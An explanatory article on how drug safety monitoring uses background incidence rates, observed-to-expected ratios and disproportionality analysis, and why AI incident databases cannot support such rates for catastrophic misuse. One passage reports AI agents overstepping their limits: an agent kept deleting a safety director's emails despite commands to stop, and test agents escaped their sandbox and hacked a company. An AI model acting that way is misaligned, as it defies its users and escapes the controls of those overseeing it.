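# Background incidence rates in drug safety and their absence for catastrophic AI misuse

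## What drug safety databases and AI incident databases record

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after approval to detect, assess and prevent harmful effects. When reports of a harm accumulate, the people who do this work have to judge whether the number is unusual. They often can, because health authorities know roughly how many people took the medicine and how common the illness is among people who did not. People who track harms from artificial intelligence (AI) have much less information for making that judgment. The hardest case is catastrophic misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, such as by releasing a pathogen or crippling a power grid. There are few or no such events to count, and there is no agreement on how to measure the opportunity for them or on how often attacks of that size would happen without AI.

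### Counts, rates and background rates

A count is the number of events. A rate is that count divided by exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. Exposure can be measured in doses given, miles driven, or person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). Epidemiologists also call exposure the denominator.

In an invented example, 100,000 people take a migraine pill in its first year, and doctors report 40 cases of a liver disease among them. In the second year, 400,000 people take it and doctors report 80 cases. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate of reported cases has fallen from 40 to 20 per 100,000 users.

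Neither rate shows whether the pill does any harm, because some people get liver disease without it. Judging that also requires the background incidence rate, which is how often an event occurs per unit of population and time in the absence of the product under study. If 25 in every 100,000 people of the same age get the disease each year without taking the pill, we should expect about 100 cases among 400,000 users even if the pill has no effect. Compared with that number, 80 cases would look reassuring.

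However, 80 reports against an expected 100 cases are reassuring only if doctors reported every case. If they reported half, there were 160 cases, and the pill is under suspicion again. The reports alone can't settle the question because they don't show what share of cases doctors reported.

### What a drug safety report contains

A spontaneous report is an unsolicited report by a patient, clinician or company that an adverse event followed use of a medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long kept such reports on drugs in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), along with reports of medication errors and of product quality complaints that led to an adverse event. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, holds such reports on vaccines. The European Medicines Agency runs a counterpart,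 EudraVigilance.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces FAERS and also displays VAERS data. Before the change, the agency processed about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, covering medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco and animal drugs as well as human medicines.

A FAERS report concerns one patient. It lists the suspect medicine, any others the patient was taking, and the patient's age, sex and country. It also describes what went wrong, using terms from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, and records whether the event was serious. VAERS reports also include details that matter for vaccines, such as the lot number and the dates of injection and first symptoms.

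Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* describes how reports reach FAERS. Patients and clinicians can voluntarily report to the FDA directly, and manufacturers send the rest. If an event is serious and not mentioned on the product's label, the manufacturer files an expedited report, which FDA slides call a 15-day report. Most other events go in non-expedited reports. The same slides, which predate the changeover, give a total of about 24 million reports, with data going back to 1969. In Europe, patients and doctors report to a national regulator or the company, which passes the case on to EudraVigilance.

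These systems do not collect reports from people who took the medicine and had no problems, which is the main reason the number of reports cannot yield a rate. The FDA warns on its public dashboard, "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports." The count of events is also unreliable. The agency warns that many reports are duplicates or lack information, and nobody has verified what the reporters wrote. A report does not establish that the medicine caused the event, which may have come from the underlying disease or another drug. An unknown share of events never reaches the agency, and that share changes over time. FDA slides list media attention among the factors that affect reporting, so alarming headlines can bring in more reports even when patients are no sicker than before.

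The reports can raise a safety signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and a harm. A signal is strong enough to justify investigation, but it isn't proof. Another set of FDA slides describes FAERS as especially good for events with a low background rate and less useful for events with a high one. If almost nobody develops a certain kind of liver failure, a reviewer will notice a handful of cases after a new drug without calculating anything. But a few hundred heart attacks among elderly patients may have nothing to do with a drug, because heart attacks are common in that age group.

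### Where the denominators come from

FAERS and VAERS do not record how many people used a product, so they cannot be used alone to calculate the number of reports per user. Exposure figures come from sales and prescription data for drugs, and from records of doses shipped or administered for vaccines. Background rates come from health records and insurance claims, which cover both well and sick people and can show how often an illness occurred among people who never had the product, or before it went on sale.

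An analyst who combines the number of reports with the number of doses given can calculate a reporting rate, such as VAERS reports per million doses. This rate is more informative than a bare count, but it is not the incidence of the illness because it omits unreported cases. If the analyst also has a background rate, they can calculate the observed-to-expected ratio by dividing the number of cases seen after exposure by the number expected from the background rate in the same people over the same period. The database of reports provides at most the number of observed cases.

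### Two collections of AI incidents

AI policy has already borrowed vocabulary from medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should have "adverse event reporting" because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm once people are using a system. The nearest public equivalents so far are AI incident databases, which collect reported harms and near-harms involving AI, mostly from news reports.

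The AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of the earliest of its kind. Anyone may submit a report, and editors decide which reports to include. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, October 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. If a company loses its AI training data through an ordinary security lapse, the loss does not count as an incident, because the AI had no part in it.

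The word "alleged" is important because the AIID's editors, like the FDA, do not judge whether each claim is true. The AIID does separate reports from incidents more clearly than FAERS. Each news story is a report and the event it describes is the incident, so when ten newspapers cover the same robotaxi crash, the editors attach ten reports to one incident.

Near harm covers only events in which something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from wiring money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. An event usually does not qualify if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The AIID would therefore normally not record a chatbot's refusal to help somebody grow a pathogen, however determined the person was.

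The collection has grown quickly. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found 657 incidents there in May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of them, and most of the leading sources were American or European newspapers. By the end of July 2026, the incident numbering had reached 1618. The editors added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026, an increase of nearly half.

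This increase does not show that AI harms also rose by nearly half. Atherton (2026) warns against such readings in *AI Incident Roundup*, and his own work shows why. At least fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. After noticing reports of manipulated videos around an election there, Atherton looked more closely at the local press and worked backwards through older stories that had received little attention abroad. Dividing incidents by population that summer would have made Kosovo appear to have one of the highest rates of AI harm in the world.

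The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which relies much more on automation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry gathers more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 of these events each day involve AI. Language models from OpenAI then sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

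The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. By mid-September 2026, OECD's *AIM* (2025) held about 17,048 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. Eight of the sixteen entries displayed for the first half of that month were hazards, including a speech in which the head of an Australian bank warned about job cuts and a forum in Beijing where experts called for talks between the United States and China. Neither event had harmed anyone, and a drug safety database would not record a comparable warning about a drug.

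The two databases also define the boundary between harm and near harm differently. In September 2026, after an alert from the FBI, police in Argentina raided the home of a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT to plan a possible school attack. AIM classifies this as a hazard because no attack took place. Under the AIID's rules, a documented plan that outsiders stopped could well count as a near harm, and therefore as an incident. A total for "AI incidents" depends on which of these case definitions (the written criteria for counting an event) its compiler used.

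Neither database measures exposure. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes aviation as its model and cites a proper rate for it, since fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No equivalent count of AI use exists for the AIID as a whole, so Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure denominator. AIM does offer a ratio. The OECD points out that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This resembles the migraine pill, where the count rose and the rate fell, except that the denominator here is news coverage. More stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the ratio without making anyone safer.

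### Misuse, malfunction and unauthorized agents

Both databases mix harms that have different causes. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm, and the AI may work as its makers intended. AIM has an entry on a syndicate in Taiwan that used voice-changing software to pose as women in romance scams and took more than NT$900 million from over 20,000 victims. In a malfunction, which Atherton and McGregor call failure, nobody intends the harm. For example, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026 and was swept away.

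Pharmacovigilance mostly deals with bad reactions to drugs that doctors prescribed in good faith. Misuse of AI is closer to deliberate poisoning with a medicine, where the poisoner chooses the victim, the dose and the moment, and changes plan when someone is watching.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks through tools and online accounts, complicate the division because they can take harmful actions that neither their users nor their developers authorized. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI safety director at Meta despite her commands to stop. Later that year OpenAI's agents got out of their closed test environment during internal security tests and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Atherton and McGregor have no separate heading for such events, which could go under failure or, where someone had given the agent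 unsafe permissions, under security. The machine-written explanation in AIM calls the OpenAI episode "a misuse or malfunction", and the same entry also covers a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Anyone counting deliberate attacks by people has to separate the events in such entries by hand.

Catastrophic misuse is a narrow category, and few of these incidents fall into it. The robotaxi and the runaway agents don't qualify because no person meant to do the damage, and the Taiwanese syndicate doesn't because the losses, though large, were nowhere near the scale of mass casualties. There is no agreed minimum number of deaths or dollars lost, so an estimate means little without the threshold its author chose. The AIID has no such minimum for entry and can include an incident as minor as a corrected court filing. Agarwal and Nene found it hard even to judge how severe an incident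 was from the information in the AIID and a similar repository, AIAAIC.

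## How observed cases are compared with a background rate

Regulators relied on observed-to-expected ratios during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, when health services vaccinated so many people at once that thousands were bound to fall ill for unrelated reasons in the following weeks. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) processed over 2.8 million safety reports on COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 and 2022 (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learned on Observed-to-Expected Analysis Using Spontaneous Reports During Mass Vaccination*).

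Sturkenboom and Law (2021), in *Landscape analysis of background rates methods*, give the formula for the expected number:

expected cases = background incidence rate × length of the risk window × number of exposures

The multiplication is easy. Most of the work lies in deciding what to multiply.

### Choosing the inputs

The analyst starts with a case definition, which has to pick out the same illness in two sets of records. Reports in the EMA's database use MedDRA terms, while background rates come from hospital and family doctors' records, which use other coding systems. If the codes on one side are broader, the observed and expected counts cover different illnesses. This happened in late 2021, when the EMA investigated vasculitis, a group of diseases that inflame the blood vessels, after the Janssen vaccine. The hospital codes could not isolate the kind of vasculitis in the reports, so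 the background rate was too high and the comparison was inconclusive. Reviewers who read the individual cases still found enough evidence to add a form of small-vessel vasculitis to the product information.

Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues recommend doing the analysis with both a narrow and a broad definition when the codes don't match well. They also advise excluding cases with another obvious cause, such as heart inflammation due to malaria, from both the observed and expected counts.

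The next step is to set the risk window, the period after a dose in which the product could plausibly cause the illness. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, experts generally expect cases between 2 and 42 days after vaccination. The same window has to apply to the observed and expected numbers in the ratio, so a case that begins on day 60 does not count as observed, and day 60 adds nothing to the expected number. A study of Moderna's vaccine, *Global Safety Assessment of Adverse Events of Special Interest*, instead assigned 21 days of risk to each dose but counted reports regardless of when the illness began. The extra cases can only raise the ratio, a bias that is reasonable when screening for problems but not when estimating the size of a risk.

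Analysts also use the window to convert doses into person-time. A million people followed for 28 days contribute about 77,000 person-years. If a second dose comes before the first window has closed, the overlap should be counted only once. Someone who has two doses 21 days apart, with a 42-day window, is at risk for 63 days, and an analyst who counts 84 will expect too many cases. Because reports take time to arrive, the EMA counted only doses given at least two weeks before it extracted the reports.

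Finally, the background rate has to come from people similar to those who were vaccinated. In one Italian database that the EMA used, the rate of clotting disorders was 40 cases per 100,000 person-years among people in their twenties and 2,056 among people over 80. An analyst who applied a single adult rate to a campaign aimed mostly at the young would expect far too many clots and could miss a real excess. Sex can matter as much as age. The link between mRNA vaccines and heart inflammation was strongest in young men, and Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues point out that the comparison would not have suggested a link without separate rates by age and sex. Health also differs between groups of the same age. Many countries vaccinated their most vulnerable patients first, and the general population's rate is too low for them.

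### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021 several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, or particular batches of it, after reports of blood clots. *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) records that the European Medicines Agency's first comparison, on 8 March, covered all clots together and found no increase. But some of the reported cases were cerebral venous sinus thrombosis (CVST), a much rarer clot in the channels that drain blood from the brain. Many of these patients also had low platelet counts, an unusual combination.

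The figures in the EMA's assessment show how an excess of CVST could go unnoticed in the total number of clotting events. By 7 March about 5.5 million people in the European Economic Area (EEA) had received the vaccine. Multiplying the number in each age group by its background rate gives about 665 clotting events expected within 14 days, but only about 3 cases of CVST. Ten additional cases of CVST would more than quadruple the CVST count but barely change the total.

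The excess became plain once the EMA narrowed both the illness and the age group. Its experts calculated that 1.35 cases of CVST would have been expected by 16 March among people under 50 within 14 days of the vaccine. Doctors and patients had reported 12, according to Technology Networks' *Oxford–AstraZeneca Vaccine Not Associated With Overall Risk of Thromboembolic Events, Says EMA*. That is a ratio of 8.9. (Simple multiplication of the EMA's published figures gives about 1.5 expected cases, perhaps because people who had the vaccine in early March had not yet completed their 14 days.)

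With only a dozen cases, chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer. Statisticians usually describe this variation with the Poisson distribution, which applies to counts of rare events that occur independently. For an observed count of 12, the 95% interval runs from about 6.2 to 21. Dividing both ends by the expected count gives an interval for the ratio, here 4.6 to 15.5. *Safety evaluation of the single-dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine among healthcare workers* describes this procedure for a South African study. Germany's regulator treats a ratio as a safety signal when the lower end of its interval is above 1, according to *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination, Germany*, so this result would have met the threshold by a wide margin.

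By 4 April, reports of CVST had risen to 169, with about 34 million people vaccinated in the EEA and the UK, according to that week's EMA statement (reproduced by the Cyprus Press and Information Office, 2021). EMA's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update* (2021) of 14 April gives the 34 million as a number of doses, which is the figure used in the formula.

A reasonable middle value for the background rate of cerebral venous thrombosis is 12 cases per million adults a year. It comes from *Association of cerebral venous thrombosis with recent COVID-19 vaccination*, in which McKeigue, Burgul and colleagues (2021) searched brain scan reports across Scotland. They measured the rate in people vaccinated 15 to 84 days earlier, not in unvaccinated people, and the counts in their paper imply that it rests on only eight cases. Still, it falls between the older estimates cited by the EMA, of 2 to 5 cases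 per million a year, and the newer ones of 13.2 from the Netherlands and 15.7 from southern Australia.

With a 28-day window, 34 million doses amount to about 2.6 million person-years. A background rate of 12 cases per million person-years gives about 31 expected cases. The 169 reports are 5.4 times that number. A 14-day window halves the person-time, so the expected number falls to about 16 and the ratio rises to 10.8. The table repeats the calculation with rates of 2 and 16 per million person-years, the lowest and highest in a published range.

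| Background rate (per million a year) | Expected in 28 days | Ratio | Expected in 14 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 32.4 | 2.6 | 64.8 |
| 12 | 31.3 | 5.4 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 41.7 | 4.0 | 20.9 | 8.1 |

The Poisson interval for a count of 169 is about 144 to 196. With the middle background rate, this gives a ratio of 4.6 to 6.3 for the longer window and 9.2 to 12.6 for the shorter one. These intervals are narrow because they cover only chance variation in the number of cases and leave out uncertainty in the background rate. In the table, the choice of background rate changes the ratio far more than chance does.

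These ratios assume that every reported case began inside the window. That was true of the first 18 cases the EMA reviewed, which began between 1 and 14 days after vaccination, with a median of 8. Early cases may be overrepresented, since a doctor is more likely to suspect the vaccine when a patient falls ill within days. Even if 100 of the 169 cases had fallen outside a 28-day window, the remaining 69 would still be more than twice the expected number.

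### Mixing a rate per dose with a rate per year

This comparison is easy to get wrong. In *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination*, Rzymski, Perek and Flisiak (2021) added the same 169 cases of CVST to 53 cases of clots in the abdominal veins and divided by 34 million people vaccinated to get 6.5 reports per million. They wrote that this might still fall within background levels, because published studies put CVST at 2 to 16 cases per million a year and the abdominal clots at 1 to 7.

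The first figure is per million people vaccinated and covers 28 days, while the others are per million people per year, so comparing them directly makes the first look too low. The two background ranges add up to between 3 and 23 cases per million a year, or between 0.2 and 1.8 per million over 28 days. The observed 6.5 cases per million is therefore at least 3.7 times the background rate.

A yearly rate can be compared directly with the observed cases only if everyone was followed for a year after the dose. Scotland began using the vaccine on 8 January and the EU authorized it on 29 January, so by 4 April even the earliest recipients had been at risk for about three months. Even if all 34 million had been followed for a full three months, which greatly overstates their time at risk, the expected number of CVST cases at the highest background rate would be 136, fewer than the 169 observed.

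Rzymski and colleagues warned that a reporting rate can't be compared directly with an incidence rate, and that reporting differs between countries. That caution is correct, but it weakens their suggestion, because voluntary reports usually miss some cases and any missing cases of CVST would make the excess larger.

Underreporting therefore cannot explain a high ratio, but it may explain a low one, as with the migraine pill. EMA's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update* of 29 March 2021 noted that reports of all clots combined were below the rate in the general population. This was weak reassurance, because clots are common enough that many doctors would not have thought to report one. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues make the same point about heart attacks and recommend repeating the calculation with several assumed levels of reporting.

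### How far the rates can move

The range of 2 to 16 for CVST is modest by the standards of the field. In *Empirical evaluation of the sensitivity of background incidence rate characterization*, Ostropolets, Li and colleagues (2021) calculated background rates for 15 illnesses in 12 databases of health records and insurance claims from several countries. The rate of a single illness differed by a factor of up to 1,000 between age groups in the same database, and by a factor of up to 100 between databases. Tenfold differences were common even for the same illness and age group, particularly for rare illnesses.

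The choice of start date also had a large effect. Researchers often begin counting on an arbitrary date, such as 1 January, but vaccinated people start their risk window at an appointment. Recorded rates are higher around appointments because people go when they are unwell and doctors find conditions during the visit. On the day of a visit and the day after, the recorded rate was on average 27 times the rate in the two days starting on 1 January. Over 28 days, it was 1.4 times as high. If the CVST rate needed the same 40% correction, the expected number of cases in 28 days would rise from 31 to 44, and the ratio of observed to expected cases would fall from 5.4 to 3.9.

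If the true background rate were ten times the estimate, the CVST excess would become a deficit. The case for a real excess therefore depends partly on knowing that the estimate cannot be that far off. For 169 cases in 28 days to be unremarkable, CVST would have to affect about 65 people per million each year, four times the highest published estimate in the table.

The Scottish researchers found that hospital discharge codes miss many cases, which makes some background rates too low. By the end of March 2021 their search of brain scans had identified 35 patients with new clots of this kind and no other evident cause, and only 17 had the right code in their discharge records. The codes also produced false cases. Scans showed that 7 of the 29 patients who appeared to qualify from their codes had an old clot, a clot with another cause or no clot at all. A background rate built from hospital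 codes contains both errors, while the observed cases it is compared with are reported by doctors who have just heard about the problem in the news.

McKeigue and colleagues also checked the result without using a rate from elsewhere. Among people who had the AstraZeneca vaccine, they found that the rate of clots was 3.2 times as high in the first 14 days after a dose as in days 15 to 84. The interval is wide, from 1.1 to 9.5, because only seven cases occurred in the first 14 days. This supports a causal link but suggests that the ratio of 10.8 may be too high. A few cases after day 14 may also have been due to the vaccine, in which case 3.2 is too low.

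### False alarms and surges of reports

In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) tested how often the method raises a false alarm. They used four large American databases to study older vaccines, including those against seasonal flu and human papillomavirus (HPV), and selected 93 conditions that no vaccine could plausibly cause. Any excess the method found in these conditions would be a false alarm, and ordinary statistical error alone would produce one about 5% of the time.

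Without adjustment, the comparison raised false alarms for between 30% and 100% of these conditions, depending on the vaccine and the database. Adjusting for age and sex helped in some cases, but 12 of 13 adjusted analyses still raised false alarms for at least 40% of the conditions. Starting the observation period at a medical visit had mixed results, cutting false alarms for the H1N1 flu vaccine from 100% to 50% in one database but raising them from 50% to 80% in another. Combining the two adjustments worked better, for example reducing false alarms for the HPV vaccine from 70% to 30% in one database.

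The researchers also added simulated cases to the records to imitate harms that raised the rate by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 4. The method missed at most 20% of these simulated harms. The researchers could reduce false alarms to the normal level by estimating the typical error from the harmless conditions and correcting for it, but the corrected method missed more of the simulated harms.

These tests used health records, which don't depend on anyone deciding to file a report, so publicity cannot explain the false alarms. The results are reason to doubt a ratio of 1.3, even if its confidence interval is narrow. The same kind of error is much less likely to explain a ratio of 5 or 10, although the tests don't rule that out.

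When cases come from voluntary reports, the result also depends on when the comparison is made. The EMA had 18 reports of CVST on 16 March 2021, two of them from India, and 169 by 4 April. Over roughly the same period, the number of people vaccinated in the EEA and the UK rose from nearly 20 million to about 34 million, which cannot account for a ninefold increase in reports. If an analyst had pooled the EEA and the UK in mid-March, with a background rate of 12 cases per million people per year and a 14-day window, the ratio of observed to expected cases would have been about 1.7. Three weeks later the same method gave 10.8. Some of the new reports probably concerned earlier illnesses that doctors had only just connected with the vaccine. Publicity may also have prompted doctors to look harder. In Scotland, scans of the brain's veins rose from about 50 a day to almost 150 in early April,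 although most of the Scottish cases linked to recent vaccination came before that increase.

Pfizer's safety staff had a similar problem on a larger scale. *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lino, Mather and colleagues, 2025) describes sudden batches of reports that arrived because a regulator had cleared its backlog, with no change in patients' experiences. One country of about 10 million people submitted as many reports as countries with over 300 million.

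### Rates prepared before they are needed

If the choice of database can change a rate tenfold, analysts who choose one after seeing the cases can strongly influence the result. Assembling rates beforehand limits that influence and saves time. Sturkenboom and Law trace the practice to 2009, when Black and colleagues argued that health authorities would need background rates ready for mass vaccination against H1N1 flu. Otherwise the public might blame the vaccine for illnesses that would have occurred anyway.

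For COVID-19, vaccine safety specialists listed the conditions to watch for, known as adverse events of special interest, and ranked them in four tiers. The first tier included anaphylaxis, Guillain-Barré syndrome and inflammation of the brain, and the fourth included hair loss. Sturkenboom and Law then searched the medical literature for the background rate of each condition. They recorded the country, age group and case definition for each rate so that users could choose one from a population similar to their own.

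The European project ACCESS calculated background rates from health databases, and the EMA used them in its clot analysis of March 2021. Where rates differed between databases, the agency used the median for its main calculation and repeated the calculation with a lower rate. A lower background rate raises the ratio of observed to expected cases, so the second calculation was less likely to miss a harm.

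Some of this work was not ready in time. ACCESS dated its draft final report 30 April 2021, when the investigation of the clots was well under way. In *Background Incidence Rates from Electronic Healthcare Databases for Vaccine Safety Monitoring*, Banga, Serradell and colleagues list late delivery among the recurring problems of the campaign, along with inconsistent case definitions and too little information about important subgroups. They call for permanent arrangements to update the rates. The EMA has since moved in that direction with a study for DARWIN EU, its network of health databases. The study, described in *Background incidence rates of selected vaccine AESIs in Europe* (2026), calculated rates from five databases by month, year, age and sex.

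Background rates need regular updates because they become outdated. The COVID-19 pandemic changed how often people saw a doctor, and the virus causes clots and heart inflammation. Researchers in Scotland took such changes into account when they later evaluated a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults* describes how they considered three background periods for each illness, rather than assuming that one historical average was enough, and checked whether the rates during the pandemic differed from the others.

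A list also covers only the illnesses its compilers thought to include. The combination of clots and low platelets after the AstraZeneca vaccine was new, and *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Durand, 2022) notes that it had neither a case definition nor a background rate. The EMA used the rate of CVST as a stand-in, which worked because CVST was already a recognized disease with its own diagnostic codes, and several countries had counted its cases.

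### What the method cannot do without

Analysts can fill some gaps in the data with estimates. When countries did not report the ages of the people they had vaccinated, the EMA assumed the same age distribution as in countries that did. The study of Moderna's vaccine had no worldwide count of injections, so it assumed that 58% of the doses distributed had been used. Such guesses add error, but an analyst can vary them to see how much the result changes.

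Missing details can still make some questions impossible to answer. European reports often omitted whether a patient had fallen ill after the first or second dose. Data on people who had received two different brands were also incomplete, so the EMA could not calculate ratios for them. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues conclude that both the reports and the vaccination records should include at least the brand, the dose, and the person's age and sex.

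To compare observed cases with a background rate, analysts need the same case definition and time window for the reports and the background data. They also need the number of exposures and a background rate from comparable people who did not receive the product. If either number is missing, they cannot calculate an expected count. The background rate for CVST was uncertain by a factor of eight, but observed cases exceeded the expected count even at the top of that range. There is no published range of comparable quality for the background rate of catastrophic attacks.

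## How drug safety finds harms without a background rate

An observed-to-expected ratio requires a background rate, but drug safety monitors find many harms without looking one up. They compare the reports on one drug with the reports on all the others, or they watch for harms so rare or distinctive that a few cases are enough. If either approach worked for AI misuse, the missing background rate would matter much less.

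### Comparing one drug with all the others

Disproportionality analysis checks whether an event makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports, compared with its share of the reports for all other drugs in the same database. It needs no exposure data.

The migraine pill from the earlier example had 80 reports of liver disease. Suppose the database holds 2,000 reports on the pill in total, and a million on other drugs.

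| | Liver disease | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine pill | 80 (a) | 1,920 (b) | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 8,000 (c) | 992,000 (d) | 1,000,000 |

Liver disease accounts for 4% of the reports on the pill and 0.8% of the reports on everything else. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 4% ÷ 0.8% = 5

If liver disease made up the same share of the pill's reports as it does of reports on other drugs, we would expect 16 such reports (0.8% of 2,000), but there are five times as many. This calculation doesn't use the number of people who took the pill. Many analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio, (a / b) ÷ (c / d), which is 5.2 here and almost equals the PRR when the event is rare.

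This method still uses a kind of background rate, but takes it from the database itself. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017), analysts assume that the other reports cover a diverse range of products, most of them unrelated to the event. The share of those reports that mention liver disease should then reflect how common it is among people taking any medicine.

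A ratio based on few reports is unreliable. With 3 liver reports out of 75, the pill's PRR would still be 5, but its 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 15, compared with 4.0 to 6.2 for 80 out of 2,000. Analysts therefore usually apply their threshold to the lower end of the interval and require a minimum number of reports, conventionally three.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried the method on the United Kingdom's database of spontaneous reports and found 481 signals for 1996–98. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, which suggests that the method finds real harms. Another 13% probably came from the disease the drug was meant to treat. The remaining 17% needed further evaluation, so the method narrowed a large number of reports to a manageable list of about 80 leads.

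However, the PRR does not measure risk. If a vaccine causes many fevers, the fever reports will shrink the share of its reports that concern blood clots, even if clots are just as frequent. If a drug doubled the risk of every illness, and people reported them all equally, all of its PRRs would be 1.

The result also depends on the comparison group. *Association of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis with mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2022) used VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, to study clots in the veins of the brain, including the CVST cases that had alarmed the EMA. By the end of September 2021, 757 of the 577,124 reports on AstraZeneca's vaccine concerned such clots, as did 756 of the 1,154,023 reports on the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Compared with the whole database, both groups had a signal. The lower end of the interval for the reporting odds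 ratio was 6.7 for AstraZeneca and 3.3 for the other two. But with the Pfizer and Moderna reports as the comparison group, the PRR for AstraZeneca is only 2.0.

By then the clots had been in the news for months, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the publicity may have increased reporting. Crisafulli, Bate and colleagues (2025) regard this as a general weakness of voluntary reports in *Interplay of Spontaneous Reporting and Longitudinal Healthcare Databases for Signal Management*. Once a safety concern is widely known, further statistics on voluntary reports become hard to interpret, and the reports cannot be used to formally test whether the drug caused the harm.

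### When one product hides another

Because the expected count comes from other products, a heavily reported product can distort it. Pharmacovigilance specialists call this masking. Suppose the comparison group gains 50,000 reports on a notorious antibiotic, 40,000 of them about liver disease, on top of the million reports on other drugs. The share of liver reports in the group rises from 0.8% to 4.6%. The expected number for the migraine pill rises from 16 to 91 and its PRR falls from 5 to 0.9, so the signal disappears even though the pill's own reports haven't changed.

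Real databases contain similar distortions. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examines reports to the FDA of osteonecrosis (the death of bone tissue) outside the jaw. As a check, it included 34 drugs with no expected link to the condition. Their reporting odds ratios should have been close to 1, but the median was 0.16. A few groups of drugs had attracted so many reports of osteonecrosis that all 34 looked protective. Bone-strengthening drugs and HIV drugs involved in lawsuits accounted for 58% of the cases. Removing the reports on those drugs raised the median to 0.38, and removing reports on steroids as well raised it to 0.44. Before these corrections, a drug that doubled the risk of osteonecrosis could easily have had a ratio of about 0.3 and escaped notice.

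This is an extreme case. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites earlier findings that serious masking is generally uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Catastrophes are rarely reported, so masking remains a concern when looking for them.

Analysts can reduce masking by removing the dominant products, as the osteonecrosis researchers did, or by analyzing age groups and regions separately. Bright, Kontsioti and colleagues (2025), in *MCSG*, automate a version of the first approach. Their algorithm estimates the background rates, sets aside any combination of drug and event with an improbable count, and then re-estimates the rates. In their tests it handled masking better than the usual methods. But it works best with many combinations, most of them occurring at the background rate, so it needs the same kind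 of database as the simpler methods.

### Why AI incident reports don't support this comparison

Drug safety monitors use large and varied databases. VigiBase has over 38 million reports from more than 150 countries. Even the much smaller data set in *A stratification method based on clustering* contains about 1.1 million records on 1,763 drugs and 877 kinds of reaction. About a third of its drug-reaction combinations were already on product labels, so even there the assumption that most reports are unrelated to the drug is only roughly true.

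AI incident databases are far smaller than drug safety databases, with thousands of entries rather than millions. They cover many kinds of event, from robotaxi crashes to romance scams, but there are few independent products to compare because a handful of companies make the most widely used general-purpose models. A news story about a cloned voice also may not identify the software.

A larger database would not solve the problem, because AI incident databases leave out the unrelated events that the method relies on. Drug safety databases include reports of heart attacks that the drug did not cause, and these coincidental reports are used to estimate the expected count. The AIID's editors try to exclude such coincidences, which is sensible for a catalog of AI harms but leaves no background for comparison.

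There are also no entries for attacks carried out without AI. An analyst could compare one AI system with another, for example by checking whether scams make up an unusually large share of the incidents involving a particular voice-cloning tool. This might be useful because it doesn't require knowing how many people use the tool. But it cannot show whether AI in general makes attacks more likely, because if every major chatbot helped people planning attacks equally, each would have a PRR of about 1.

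For catastrophic misuse, the cells of the table are also empty. If one model has no cases and the others have none, the PRR is zero divided by zero. After one case for that model, the denominator is still zero, and one case is below the usual minimum of three reports.

Editors' interests and publicity can distort the reports that do exist. For example, the AIID's batch of incidents from Kosovo raises the expected share of election videos for every AI system in the comparison, much as the antibiotic raised the expected share of liver disease.

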